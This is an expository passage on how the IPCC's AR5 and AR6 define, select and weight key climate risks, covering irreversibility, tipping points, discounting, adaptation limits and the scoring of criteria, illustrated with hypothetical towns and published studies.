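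In his example, losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but trivial, and nobody would write a special law to prevent it. Permanently losing a large forest full of wildlife is serious. On this reading, irreversibility makes an already substantial harm worse. AR6's decision to place irreversibility under magnitude fits this reading well, though the IPCC doesn't give this explanation. The objection still has some force against authors who use "irreversible" without saying what people would lose, for how long, and whether anyone could restore or replace it. Buhr and colleagues found that some articles use the word mainly as a warning.

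Preventing one irreversible loss may also cause another. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and Sunstein notes that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could bring irreversible harms of its own. The judge Richard Posner described modest cuts now as buying an option to slow warming later at lower cost. Fisher thought the same reasoning could, in the abstract, favour either early investment or delay. Sunstein favoured larger cuts because the likely losses from climate change seemed great enough to justify the unrecoverable expense. This disagreement is about policy, so an IPCC author can rate the loss of an ice sheet as more severe because it is permanent, without deciding how much anyone should pay to prevent it.

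### Thresholds and cascades

A threshold is a point beyond which the size or speed of an impact increases sharply. Suppose the coastal town builds a wall that holds back surges of up to 2 metres. Surges of 1.5 and 1.9 metres both do no damage, but one of 2.1 metres floods the low quarter, so the residents get little warning from past surges. A small error in the forecast can also lead to a large error in the expected harm.

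Crossing a threshold isn't always irreversible; the water in the town, for example, will drain away. At a tipping point, however, the change begins to sustain itself. An ice sheet might start to retreat when warming reaches 2°C, and as it melts, its surface would sink into warmer air, which melts it further. Cooling the planet back to 1.9°C might not stop the retreat, and the ice might grow back only if warming fell below 0.5°C. Scientists call this gap between the point of collapse and the point of recovery "hysteresis".

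The climate scientist Tim Lenton calls this kind of tipping-point change irreversible because recovery needs a larger change in conditions than returning below the tipping point. In the passage that Buhr and colleagues quote, he adds that a change reversible in principle may not be reversible in practice. Other articles they reviewed reserve "permanently irreversible" for a system that would not recover even after that larger change in conditions. An author who writes only that an ice sheet may pass an "irreversible tipping point" could mean either kind of irreversibility.

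In a cascade, harm spreads beyond the people and places that the hazard hit first. If a flood cuts the only road out of the town, people on dry ground may be unable to reach a hospital. In the Mokwa disaster, heavy rain caused flash floods that brought down bridges, roads and a nearby dam.

Trade can spread the harm much further. Oppenheimer and colleagues describe how a local crop failure can raise food prices on the world market and leave people hungry on another continent, even if their own weather was good. An assessment limited to the first country would include the lost harvest but not the hunger it caused abroad.

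Cascades make magnitude difficult to measure because they have no obvious end. An author has to decide how far to follow them and where one system stops and another begins. Higher food prices abroad are an effect beyond the system for a chapter on a single country, but inside it for a global chapter. Adding up the magnitudes of the IPCC's eight risk clusters would also count some harm twice, because the IPCC acknowledges that the clusters still overlap. Some AR6 risks to water, for example, also appear as risks to food or health.

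Undercounting is probably the bigger problem. Oppenheimer and colleagues had high confidence that earlier assessments had overlooked some key risks, because researchers had not yet quantified many important interactions. Authors applying the criterion are meant to look for cascades, but they may lack the studies they need to do so.

### Probability multiplied by consequences

Likelihood is easier to define. Other things being equal, a more probable harm is a greater risk. Two harms are harder to compare when the more probable one is also smaller. The AR5 formula appears to solve this by multiplying probability by consequences to get a single number. AR4 had defined risk in the same way.

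Consider one hazard with a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, and another with a 0.5 per cent chance of killing 1,000,000. The expected tolls are equal:

0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 deaths

0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 deaths

The criteria need not rate the two hazards equally. The 50 per cent hazard meets the likelihood criterion much more clearly, but the hazard that could kill a million people has a hundred times the magnitude. The larger disaster might also overwhelm hospitals and food supplies far beyond the area it struck. If the million people were most of a small country's population, their deaths could end a language and a culture. The expected toll leaves out these effects because it counts only deaths, and counts them all equally.

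There is a serious case for multiplying likelihood by deaths, because the product predicts the total number of deaths over many separate hazards. If 200 independent hazards each had a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, about 100 would strike, killing about a million people in total. If 200 each had a 0.5 per cent chance of killing a million people, about one would strike, also killing about a million. Someone who thinks every death matters equally and wants to save as many lives as possible has good reason to treat the two kinds of hazard alike.

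This reasoning works best for an insurer with many unrelated policies. The world has only one climate, and warming can increase many risks at the same time, so good luck in one place may not offset bad luck in another. A society may also reasonably take special care to avoid a disaster it could not recover from, even if the expected number of deaths is no higher. People who disagree about this may agree on every fact in the example.

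Long before the IPCC used the formula "probability times consequence", Kaplan and Garrick called it misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. In their account, an analyst lists what could go wrong, how likely each scenario is and what damage it would do. The analyst can then draw a curve showing how likely the damage is to reach or exceed each level.

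The curve shows how the two hazards differ. The chance of at least 10,000 deaths is 50 per cent for the first and 0.5 per cent for the second. The chance of at least 100,000 deaths is zero for the first and still 0.5 per cent for the second. The expected toll reduces the curve to a single average, and Kaplan and Garrick thought no single number could convey a risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), writing on quantitative risk analysis, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes.

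### Key risks without a probability

AR6 does not require authors to calculate a product or a curve. It defines risk as a potential for harm, and Reisinger and colleagues explain that authors need not quantify the consequences or their likelihood. The IPCC can therefore include harms that have no common unit, as well as harms whose probability nobody can estimate well, which Reisinger and colleagues say is usually true of large singular events.

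Likelihood is hard to estimate partly because it depends on human choices. The chance that a surge kills hundreds of people in the coastal town in 2080 depends on global emissions, how many people live there by then and whether the council builds shelters. No long record of similar cases exists from which to estimate the odds. An author can still say that if the sea rises by half a metre and the town builds no shelters, a large surge would probably kill many residents. AR6 explicitly allows the likelihood of a risk to be conditional on such assumptions about hazard, exposure or vulnerability.

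The IPCC can call a risk key without giving it an overall probability. Its authors explain how large the harm would be, whether it would be permanent, under what conditions it could happen, and why those conditions are plausible. Where there were too few studies of the future, AR6 relied on how exposed and vulnerable people already were and on the expectation that the hazard would become more frequent or intense. The IPCC admits that this approach ignores later changes in exposure, vulnerability and adaptation, but points out that it is based on observed experience.

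Every future holds some potential for harm, so the definition of risk could cover almost anything. Reisinger and colleagues try to prevent this. They note that leaving the house could lead to an accident, but on an ordinary day nobody would call it a risk that needs managing, though during a pandemic the description might make sense. They say that authors who can't give a probability should describe the potential for harm in some other way that helps people decide whether to take it seriously and how it compares with the dangers of the alternatives.

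The guidance also uses the word "risk" only for uncertain harms. More air conditioning is sure to increase electricity demand, so Reisinger and colleagues would call that increase a trade-off.

Kaplan and Garrick would have argued that every risk can be given a probability. They treat probability as a degree of belief, which people need precisely when data are lacking. In their example, a basket holds lottery coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. If a person is as confident that an event will happen as that a coupon drawn from the basket will be numbered 632 or lower, that person gives the event a probability of 0.632, even if it can happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick would even assign a probability to a final category for scenarios that nobody has thought of yet.

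AR4 cites climate studies that asked experts for their subjective probabilities, so AR6 could in principle have given numbers for more of its key risks. But the experts may disagree widely, and a figure such as 3 per cent can look like a measurement when it is closer to an informed guess. The figure may also be out of date as soon as governments change their policies.

Leaving the number out has a drawback too. If an author writes only that a harm "could" occur, one reader may assume a chance of one in three and another a chance of one in a thousand. For the hazard that could kill a million people, the first reader would expect a toll of more than 300,000 and the second a toll of 1,000. Readers would often learn more from a rough range, with its assumptions, than from the word "potential", even where the authors had little confidence in the range.

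## Timing, persistence and the ability to respond

Two harms of the same size and probability can differ in when they arrive, how quickly they grow and how long their causes last. AR6 treats all three as aspects of timing. They matter largely because they limit what people can do about a harm, so timing is hard to judge separately from the ability to respond, the last of the four criteria.

### How soon and how fast

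The IPCC rates earlier and faster-growing risks as more severe because they give people and ecosystems less chance to adapt. Suppose the imaginary coastal town needs 15 years to plan, pay for and build a sea wall. If dangerous surges become common in 40 years, the council can wait up to 25 years to start and still finish in time. If they become common in 10 years, the residents will face them without a wall for five years, even if the council starts now.

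Water supply has the same problem on a larger scale. Dams and long-distance pipelines can take decades to plan and build, and they are expensive and hard to undo. Forecasts of regional rainfall are very uncertain. A government may run out of time if it waits for better forecasts, but building early risks putting the project in the wrong place. The IPCC thinks a substantial shortfall in adaptation is relatively likely around 2050, at about 2°C of warming, in areas that include northern China, northern Africa and large parts of Mexico and the southern United States.

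The speed of a change matters as well as its date. If the sea rises by a metre over 200 years, a coastal town can replace each house further uphill as it wears out. If the same rise takes 50 years, people have to abandon houses that are still sound.

Wild species may not survive a fast change that they could have kept up with if it were slower. AR6 gives the example of solar radiation management, which reflects sunlight away from Earth. If governments used it for decades while emissions stayed high and then stopped abruptly, the warming this had masked would arrive very quickly. Many thousands of species could be at risk of extinction because they could not move fast enough to stay in a suitable climate.

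In AR4, the IPCC added that rapid change in one system can weaken another, as when failed harvests leave people malnourished and more prone to disease. The speed of change may also affect whether a harm happens. *The impact of Earth structure on Antarctic ice sheet tipping thresholds* (Wullenweber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that fast warming could trigger abrupt ice loss at lower temperatures than very slow warming.

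### Why discounting is a different argument

Some people would rate a later harm as less severe simply because it is later. Economists express this by discounting, which reduces the weight of a harm by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a discount rate *r*, a harm *t* years away has a present weight of

harm ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a million deaths 300 years from now would count as much as about 50,000 deaths today. At 3 per cent they would count as much as about 140, and at zero as much as a million. AR4 noted widespread disagreement about the right rate, and said the choice could influence whether a decision-maker calls a distant harm "key".

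People in the future will have as much to lose by drowning as people do now, even though there are good reasons to discount future money. Investments grow, and people who are richer in the future will miss a given sum less. Distant harms are also often less certain, but the likelihood criterion already covers that, so counting it again under timing would lower the rating twice.

The remaining claim is that a death matters less because it happens later. Defenders can argue that most people feel stronger duties to their own children than to remote descendants, and that giving every future generation equal weight might require enormous sacrifices now. Opponents can reply that when a person is born has no more bearing on the value of their life than where they are born. This is an ethical disagreement that climate data cannot settle.

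The practical argument about time to adapt doesn't depend on this claim. Suppose a plant lives only on one mountaintop and will die out when the summit becomes too warm. If nobody can move it or preserve it elsewhere, a century's notice doesn't help, so only discounting gives a reason to rate its extinction in 2140 as less severe than its extinction in 2040. For the town and its wall, by contrast, even someone who discounts nothing should prefer the later flood, provided that the council uses the extra years.

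AR4 says that people are more likely to consider an impact key if they expect it soon. This describes how people judge, but it does not show which of the two arguments they have in mind or whether they are right.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

The difference matters for the West Antarctic ice sheet, AR4's example of "delayed irreversibility", because its collapse could become unavoidable long before most of the resulting sea level rise occurs.

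Most of this ice sheet rests on bedrock below sea level. Warm seawater melts the ice from beneath, and the place where it begins to float moves inland. Where the bedrock slopes downwards inland, the retreat exposes thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes further retreat. Past a certain point the loss sustains itself. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) puts the eventual sea level rise at about three metres.

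That point may be close. In *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026) used a computer model to raise the temperature in small steps and follow the long-term response of 18 parts of the Antarctic ice sheet. They found a first threshold, possibly as low as 1–2°C of warming, beyond which West Antarctica eventually loses about 40 per cent of its ice that rests below sea level. That loss would raise sea level by roughly 2 metres, according to ICCI's *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss* (2026). The world has already warmed by about 1.3°C, according to PIK's announcement of the research, *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026), though the ice loss would take centuries.

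An assessment that stopped at 2100 would count less than 5 per cent of the sea-level rise from a total collapse of Thwaites Glacier, one of the least stable parts of West Antarctica. UC Irvine (2026) reported a new model in which the glacier adds up to 3 centimetres by 2100, twice the earlier projections. Its total collapse would add an estimated 65 centimetres, according to Euronews' *The Doomsday Glacier is ‘committed’ to melting. Can we stop it?* (2026).

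On the practical argument, much depends on whether the deadline is for adapting or for preventing the harm. Coastal towns would have centuries to move, which makes the risk less severe than the same sea-level rise within a lifetime. But the time left to prevent the collapse may be only a few decades, or may already have passed, so a risk can be urgent even though its consequences are far off. Discounting at 3 per cent a year makes almost any loss three centuries away negligible, even if the last chance to prevent it is next year.

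Scientists do not yet know whether that chance has gone. In *Mass Loss From Thwaites Glacier Continues Even Without Ocean Melting*, Williams, Trevers and colleagues (2026) used three ice-sheet models to simulate 150 years without any melting by the ocean, which is far more favourable to the ice than anything governments could achieve. The neighbouring Pine Island Glacier began to gain ice within seven years, but Thwaites kept losing it in every simulation.

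The losses from Thwaites slowed over time, however, so the glacier could be approaching a new stable state. *Thwaites Glacier loses ice even without ocean melting* (2026), a conference abstract about the experiment, states that cooling the ocean could not undo the past retreat, but that this does not mean the glacier is committed to irreversible retreat in future. Part of the loss also appears to be a response to an earlier disturbance, perhaps an unusually warm period in the 1940s that may have been natural. This makes Thwaites a less clear example of *anthropogenic* interference.

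In AR6's assessment of the reasons for concern, the IPCC treats risks that take a very long time to develop as "of lower concern than more imminent risks", but adds that very large changes can still be very important when they are far in the future, especially if they are irreversible. It gives no discount rate. It also does not say whether distant harms are of lower concern because people can prepare for them or because they matter less, which a reader who rejects discounting would need to know.

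### Persistent causes

Persistence is how long the conditions behind a risk, such as chronic poverty, last. AR6 contrasts persistent risks with temporary ones, which may come from a brief rise in vulnerability during a conflict or economic downturn.

Duration matters because a hazard is more likely to strike during a longer period without protection. If a deadly surge has a 1 per cent chance of striking the town in any year, and the town's only shelter is closed for a year of repairs, the chance of a surge during the repairs is 1 per cent. If the town is too poor to build a shelter for 50 years, the chance of at least one such surge in that time is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent.

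How long a cause lasts doesn't determine whether its harm can be reversed. A poor district may flood every few years for half a century, with the residents repairing their homes each time. But a single year of civil war can cause deaths from starvation if it stops food deliveries during a drought. The district needs a lasting improvement in its housing or income, whereas the country at war needs food to get through that year.

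Economic growth does not necessarily remove a persistent cause of vulnerability. In Vietnam's Mekong Delta, landlessness and continuing poverty have left some people more vulnerable despite strong growth. Disasters can also prolong the conditions that made them so harmful. AR6 cites one estimate that economies recover from climate-related disasters after two years on average, and others in which the effects of cyclones last for 15 to 20 years. If the longer estimates are right, a country hit by a cyclone every decade never fully recovers, and the damage from each storm leaves it more vulnerable to the next.

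### The five vulnerability criteria in a Sahel village

Oppenheimer and colleagues cite the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, as a region where risks have persisted for decades. A hypothetical farming village there can show how the five AR5 criteria for a key vulnerability work together.

The village relies on rain to grow its millet, so it meets the criterion of exposure to drought. The system at risk is the village's food supply, which most people would consider important.

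The criterion on limited capacity covers both coping and adaptation. Coping means protecting the present way of life within its existing constraints, while adaptation involves learning and changing that way of life. After a bad harvest, a family might cope by selling its goats to buy grain, or adapt by growing a crop that needs less water or agreeing new rules with its neighbours about shared land. It can sell the goats only once, and the IPCC found that some poorer African households could not afford adaptations such as drought-tolerant crops.

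The village's weakness is persistent if its causes are hard to change. Insecure land rights, for example, give farmers little reason to dig wells or plant trees in fields they may lose next year. Finally, several stresses may combine. If fighting closes the road to market during a drought, grain becomes expensive just when every family is trying to sell its goats.

In this example, poverty limits the family's capacity to cope, makes its vulnerability persistent and leaves it less able to withstand several stresses at once. An assessor could therefore record three criteria as met because of one fact. That may be reasonable, since poverty does harm in all three ways, but the problem with counting criteria is that they are not independent pieces of evidence when they are met for the same reason.

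### Ways of responding

In AR6, a risk is more severe if people or ecosystems have little ability to reduce the hazard, reduce exposure or vulnerability, or cope afterwards. The coastal town could restore a mangrove forest to weaken the waves, move its clinic uphill, add upper floors to its houses, and keep boats and medicines ready. But it can do almost nothing by itself about global sea level, which depends on other countries' emissions. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore considered what societies can do together to reduce a hazard. The world may be able to manage a risk even when the people who face it have few options of their own.

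Some responses reduce a risk much more than others. In one projection that AR6 cites, with high warming and a highly vulnerable population, heat kills an additional 10 people per 10,000 each year by 2100. Adaptation beyond what rising incomes would bring reduces this to 7. Combining that adaptation with limiting warming to a medium level reduces it to about 1. Adaptation can achieve more elsewhere. Early work on roads, runways and buildings in Alaska could cut the cost of climate damage there by 45 per cent.

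Some ways of reducing a hazard work only while people keep them up. The particles that governments might put in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight would last one to three years, whereas warming from carbon dioxide persists for a century or more. Other hazards may continue even after their cause has ended. ICCI's *Intense Ocean Warming, Even If Temporary, Could Trigger Major Antarctic Ice Loss* (2026) describes simulations in which 14 large Antarctic ice streams continued to retreat for centuries after temperatures had returned from extreme warming to present levels.

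A response can be technically possible but unavailable in practice. AR4 told assessors to consider money, knowledge, side effects, timeliness, whether anyone has an incentive to act, and whether the measure fits people's preferences. An engineer may be able to design a wall for the town, but it may never be built if the council cannot borrow the money or residents refuse to lose the beach.

### Soft and hard limits

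In AR6, a limit to adaptation is the point at which adapting can no longer protect people's objectives, or a system's needs, from intolerable risk. The limit is soft if practicable and affordable options may appear later, and hard if no further adaptation is possible.

Boigu Island in Australia illustrates the difference between soft and hard limits. Its residents want to keep their homes and way of life. They have a sea wall and drains, and they have raised their houses, but high tides still flood the land and leave salt in the soil. The island has little higher ground, and the community lacks the money and technical help for better defences. The IPCC sees a soft limit approaching, which outside funding and expertise could push back. If the sea keeps rising and nobody provides more protection, the island may become uninhabitable, which would be a hard limit.

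The limit depends on what the islanders want. Moving would be a successful adaptation if they only wanted to earn a living somewhere safe, but they want to stay, so moving would mean giving up their objective. For this reason, the IPCC accepts that limits depend partly on values.

AR6 attaches warming levels to some limits:

| What reaches a limit | Type | Warming level | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
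| Wild species and ecosystems adapting unaided | Hard | From 1.5°C | High |
| Coastal protection by reefs, mangroves and marshes | Hard | From 1.5°C | Medium |
| Measures against heat stress and heat deaths | Soft and hard | From 1.5°C | High |
| Restoration and management of coral reefs | Hard | Above 2°C | High |
| New crop varieties as a way to offset global harvest losses | Hard | Above 2°C | None stated |
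| Water management | Hard | From 3°C | Medium |
| People and health systems coping with heat in Europe | Hard | Above 3°C | High |
| Artificial snow for European tourism | Soft | 3°C | High |

These figures are less certain than they look in a table. The IPCC drew on a review of 1,682 publications about how people are adapting, and found that much of the evidence described obstacles, such as lack of money, but gave little detail on the conditions under which they become limits. Calling a limit hard also implies that no future technology will overcome it. That is easy to accept for a species with no cooler ground left to move to, but harder for crops, because plant breeders may develop varieties that nobody can foresee today.

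On Boigu, a soft limit turns hard partly because people fail to act in time. A soft limit is therefore not always less serious than a hard one, because better options may arrive too late. Lissner, Möller and colleagues (2024) warn in *Climate adaptation becomes less effective as the world warms* that existing limits and barriers could take decades to overcome, particularly in vulnerable countries. Some small islands may not have that long, because AR6 projects that their freshwater supplies will reach a hard limit by 2060 with intermediate emissions, by 2040 with very high emissions, and by 2030 with both very high emissions and ice-sheet collapse.

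In July 2026, during wildfires across Western Europe, the climate scientist Johan Rockström said that worsening heat and fire would probably take people past "the limits of adaptation", according to WUSF's *Climate adaptation at its limits, says one scientist* (2026). That is one expert's forecast, but the IPCC found that coastal communities in Samoa had already reached soft limits. Sea walls there need constant repair and cost too much to extend to every village, and large swells often destroy newly planted trees.

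### Rating a risk before anyone has responded

If severity depends on people's ability to respond, an author has to forecast what people will do, which is harder than forecasting sea level. If the author rates a flood risk as severe, a government may build a wall in response, and the flood may then do little damage. The rating would seem exaggerated, even though it was the reason for the wall. But if the author expects the government to act and therefore rates the risk as low, the government could lose its reason to act.

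In AR6, the IPCC rated the risks in its eight clusters under different levels of adaptation. "Low" adaptation means that today's trends continue, and "high" means close to the maximum that people could achieve. The teams also varied warming, exposure and vulnerability. They could then say under which combinations a risk would become severe, without predicting which combination would occur.

For the coastal town, an author might write that a 2-metre surge in 2080 would be severe under low adaptation but not under high adaptation. Residents would learn that the outcome depends partly on what they do. But AR6 found that even high adaptation may not prevent severe harm to Arctic coastal communities, people who depend on coral reefs, some ecosystems and some water supplies. For these risks, forecasting how much people will adapt matters less, and the case for cutting emissions is stronger.

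The method still requires judgement about what "close to the maximum" includes. When experts assessed unique and threatened ecosystems for the reasons for concern, they considered restoring and protecting land on a very large scale worldwide, but decided this was probably infeasible because it would compete with food production. Someone more optimistic about future farming might have included it and reached a lower risk rating.

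Some combinations of levels can also be unlikely. The IPCC acknowledges that adaptation and vulnerability are intertwined, and that it separated them to show how much each contributes. But the poverty that makes a town vulnerable also keeps it from building walls and shelters, so a rating for high vulnerability with high adaptation may describe a future that would require a lot of outside money. AR6 does not give the probability of each level of adaptation, so a government deciding which towns to help first would still have to estimate it.

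## How author teams turn criteria into a list of key risks

In both AR5 and AR6, the regional and sectoral chapter teams chose the key risks in their own fields, and a smaller group then sorted them into a short list for the whole report. The teams had criteria but no set threshold for meeting them, so each team had to decide when a risk qualified as key.

### Selection in AR5

Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested an order for applying the criteria. Authors would first ask whether a climate hazard could reach a society or ecosystem. If so, they would ask how prone that society or ecosystem was to harm and whether the consequences could be severe. They would then consider how important the system was and how well it could cope and adapt, and finally whether the harm would be irreversible and its causes persistent.

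Only the first of these steps can rule out a risk by itself. The others give reasons for or against calling a risk key. A key risk usually met more than one criterion but did not need to meet them all.

The chapter authors made these choices by expert judgement. Mach and colleagues count 142 key risks in the finished volume. *Burning Embers*, a history of the IPCC's risk diagrams by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, gives the number as 102. The counts may differ because the two sources treated risks to individual cities differently. Only 26 of the regional key risks reached the summary for policymakers, the part that most governments read.

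AR5 also left out some potential impacts that its author teams thought highly relevant, because they had too little evidence to reach medium or high confidence. In some regions, hardly anyone had studied the effects of climate change on biodiversity, migration or even crop yields. A risk may therefore be missing from the list because too little research has been done on it. *Further understanding "severe climate risk"* (Magnan, O'Neill and Garschagen, 2023) still found severe climate risks largely under-studied.

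AR5's confidence rating for a key risk reflected both the number of criteria the risk met and the strength of the evidence, so a reader cannot tell whether "medium confidence" means that the evidence was thin or that the risk met few criteria.

### Scores for 97 risks

AR5 also rated each key risk on five levels, from "very low", meaning that a system was well within a margin of safety, to "very high", meaning that it was dangerously far outside. Each risk had eight ratings. These covered the present, 2030–2040, and 2080–2100 with either 2°C or 4°C of warming, each rated once assuming that adaptation would continue as now and once assuming that it would be much more ambitious.

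Mach and colleagues converted the ratings to numbers on a scale from 0 to 5, from 0.5 for "very low" to 4.5 for "very high", with each level one unit above the last. They left out the city-level risks and one risk with missing ratings, and averaged the ratings for the remaining 97.

| Period and warming | Average with current adaptation | Average with high adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 2.1 | 1.5 |
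| 2030–2040 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 2080–2100, 2°C | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 2080–2100, 4°C | 4.3 | 3.4 |

With current adaptation, the average rises from between "low" and "medium" today to nearly "very high" at 4°C. High adaptation could bring the average slightly below today's level in the 2030s, but not at the end of the century, even at 2°C. Holding warming to 2°C instead of 4°C lowers the average by 0.9, and so does raising adaptation from current to high at either temperature.

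Mach and colleagues warn that the levels are not necessarily comparable between sectors or regions. Each team made its own trade-offs between probability, scale and severity. One team might rate the near-certain destruction of coral reefs in a few places, while another rates the near-certain loss of a small part of the harvest almost everywhere. Teams also had different expectations about how societies would develop. An average of 2.9 is hard to interpret when one team's "high" may be another's "medium".

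The differences between the rows are probably more reliable than the averages, since the same team rated the same risk each time. But Mach and colleagues suspect that the scale had too few levels for some authors. A risk already rated "very high" at 2°C cannot be rated higher at 4°C, so the table may understate the benefit of limiting warming. The scale also rests on the assumption that the step from "low" to "medium" is as large as the step from "high" to "very high", though nobody had asked the authors to make the steps equal. The apparent tie between cutting emissions and adapting depends on that assumption.

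### From 122 risks to eight clusters

AR6 started the same way. The IPCC asked chapter authors to name risks that could become severe, describe the changes in hazard, exposure or vulnerability that might make them severe, and list the main ways of adapting. By mid-February 2020 they had listed 122 risks, and the team writing the chapter on key risks took about a month to settle on eight clusters.

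Eight of that chapter's authors, about half the team, first worked separately to rate how well each of the 122 risks fit each of 18 candidate clusters, eight from AR5 and ten from AR6's first draft. O'Neill and colleagues had them enter 1 for some fit, 2 for a moderate to good fit and 3 for a very good fit, or say that they lacked the expertise to judge. A risk could fit several clusters, and assessors could propose new ones. They had to judge each risk by the description in its original chapter, not by their own ideas about indirect effects. For example, an assessor who believed that failed harvests lead to war was not supposed to put a harvest risk under conflict unless the original chapter had made that link.

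Two lead authors turned the results into a proposal, which the whole chapter team discussed and revised in early March. The team then consulted a group of authors from other chapters. The IPCC says this group had about 20 people, though O'Neill and colleagues name only 14. Seven of those 14 later helped assess the clusters, so this was a check by close colleagues. The earlier list of ten clusters had already gone through the IPCC's ordinary review.

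The scores in the grid measured how well each risk fitted a cluster, not how severe it was, and nobody ranked the 122 risks by severity during this process. Experts used their judgement to choose the final clusters, weighing the scores alongside concerns such as avoiding overlap and representing the full range of risks.

### Instructions to the assessment teams

A team of four to nine people then assessed each cluster. O'Neill and colleagues gave the teams five steps:

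1. Choose the most prominent key risks in the cluster, usually no more than three because space was short.
2. Mark in a table which criteria matter for judging each of these risks severe.
3. Identify the drivers that could combine to make it severe. On a coast, these might be damaged ecosystems, new building on land that floods, weak protection policies and a rising sea.
4. Write a paragraph on each risk, showing how the drivers lead to a severe outcome.
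5. Consider whether the risks could interact to produce severe outcomes.

In the fourth step, a team could discuss all the criteria it had marked or only the most influential one, so a finding of severity could rest on a single criterion. The table also had a row for importance, but the template made it optional, in line with the chapter's decision not to judge importance.

Many of the first drafts, in May 2020, described a broad range of impacts without saying which were severe. About half covered severe outcomes in developing countries but ignored the possibility of such outcomes in rich ones. O'Neill and colleagues asked teams to consider more varied settings and to specify "severe risks to whom", so that a local disaster would not look unimportant because it affected few people.

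AR6 teams had to limit their assessment to the part of a risk that climate change causes. AR5's five-level ratings covered risk from all causes, so "high" in the AR5 table and "severe" in AR6 mean different things even for the same subject.

At the end, each team entered its results in a shared table. It rated the warming and vulnerability needed for a severe outcome as low, medium or high, rated adaptation as low or high, and copied in the sentences from its own text that supported these ratings. Readers can therefore check the ratings, and some look inconsistent. The water and infrastructure teams rated today's vulnerability as "medium". The health team rated it as "high" for diseases such as malaria, as did the peace team for armed conflict. There may be good reasons for the difference, since the people most exposed to malaria are already highly vulnerable. One entry on ecosystems has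 a "high" rating for vulnerability but only a question mark where the supporting sentence should be.

O'Neill and colleagues expected such differences and did not try to remove them. They told teams that a level had to make sense within its own cluster, and they planned to warn readers in the published figure not to compare levels across clusters.

### Counting criteria

AR6 leaves the weighting of its four criteria to the authors, and the IPCC adds only that "in general, the more criteria are met, the higher is the risk". This rule is reasonable when other things are equal. If two floods would do the same damage, the one coming sooner is the greater risk. The rule becomes unreliable when several criteria reflect the same fact, as they did with poverty in the Sahel village.

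AR6's shorter list has the same weakness. Suppose a surge would kill 50 people in the imaginary coastal town, but only 5 if the town had warnings and shelters. The town is too poor to provide them and is likely to stay poor. An author could record this poverty under three criteria: magnitude, because it raises the number of deaths from 5 to 50; timing, because it is likely to persist; and ability to respond, because the town cannot pay for warnings and shelters.

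Persistence adds some information, since a town that stays poor for decades will probably face more surges without protection. The entry under ability to respond adds much less. The IPCC's definition of magnitude already accounts for exposure and vulnerability, and the figure of 50 deaths is already based on the town having no shelters. Counting the lack of shelters again makes the risk look worse without adding any information.

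An author can avoid this by giving two magnitudes, 50 deaths without shelters and 5 with them. The difference shows how much the ability to respond matters. AR6 similarly assesses each cluster under low and high adaptation, and this practice is a better guide than the number of criteria met.

Timing and ability to respond also overlap, since a risk may be hard to respond to mainly because it comes early. For example, storm surges may arrive before a town can finish its sea wall.

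A count also ignores how strongly a risk meets each criterion. A flood that would soon kill 20 people in a place that will remain poor and undefended could meet three criteria. A dam failure above a prosperous city might kill 5,000 people but meet only the magnitude criterion. Few people would call the flood the greater risk, even though it meets more criteria.

Even a trivial harm can meet some of the criteria. For example, a beach might be about to lose a few centimetres of sand that nobody can put back. The likelihood criterion excludes such harms because it refers to the probability of "high-magnitude consequences", but the criteria for timing and ability to respond have no such restriction. In practice, magnitude is probably a precondition, because a key risk must by definition be potentially severe. Magnan and colleagues also emphasise thresholds, irreversibility and cascading effects,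 all of which AR6 lists under magnitude. This is another reason to doubt that the four criteria should count equally.

The AR6 teams did not have to add up the criteria they had marked, so double counting did not affect any official score. It could still influence a discussion in which someone argues that a risk must be severe because it meets every criterion.

### Explicit weights

The obvious alternative is to score each criterion and state its weight:

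Total = (w₁ × magnitude) + (w₂ × likelihood) + (w₃ × timing) + (w₄ × inability to respond)

The following invented scores run from 0 to 3, with 3 the worst.

| Risk | Magnitude | Likelihood | Timing | Inability to respond | Total, equal weights | Total, magnitude × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of an ice sheet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Deadly heatwaves in a city | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 13 |

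The heatwaves rank first if all the criteria have equal weight, but the ice sheet ranks first if the weight on magnitude is tripled. A reader who disagrees with the result can see how it was produced and try other weights. When a team instead weighs the criteria in discussion, its members may use quite different weights without noticing.

But someone has to defend choosing 3 over 2, and no measurement can settle that choice. Adding scores also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a harm of zero magnitude that is certain, immediate and unavoidable would score 9, the same as the deadly heatwaves. Weights also don't stop poverty from being counted three times, unless someone lowers them to allow for the overlap.

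The IPCC tried a points system in its 2019 special report on the oceans and ice. Eight authors assessed four kinds of low-lying coast, including rich cities and urban atolls, for a sea-level rise of 43, 84 or 110 centimetres by 2100. They scored nine measures of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, such as coastal erosion and the density of buildings, and took points off for responses such as building defences or moving people away. They divided the possible totals, from 0 to 75, into nine bands. Zommers and colleagues think this made the assessment more transparent, but say someone still needs to check how well the totals reflect actual risk.

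Researchers face similar choices when they combine finished ratings. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, collected all the panel's coloured risk diagrams in a database. To average the ratings, they gave "undetectable" a value of 0, "moderate" 1, "high" 2 and "very high" 3, so a high risk counts twice as much as a moderate one. They accept that any such scale is partly arbitrary. They also point out that a risk rated high in several regions counts several times in the regional average but once in the global one.

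Marbaix and colleagues tested one of their choices by giving each chapter the same total weight, however many risks it had illustrated. The averages hardly changed, which suggests that chapters with many diagrams did not distort the result. This check does not test whether "high" should count twice as much as "moderate".

### The colours and the "very high" level

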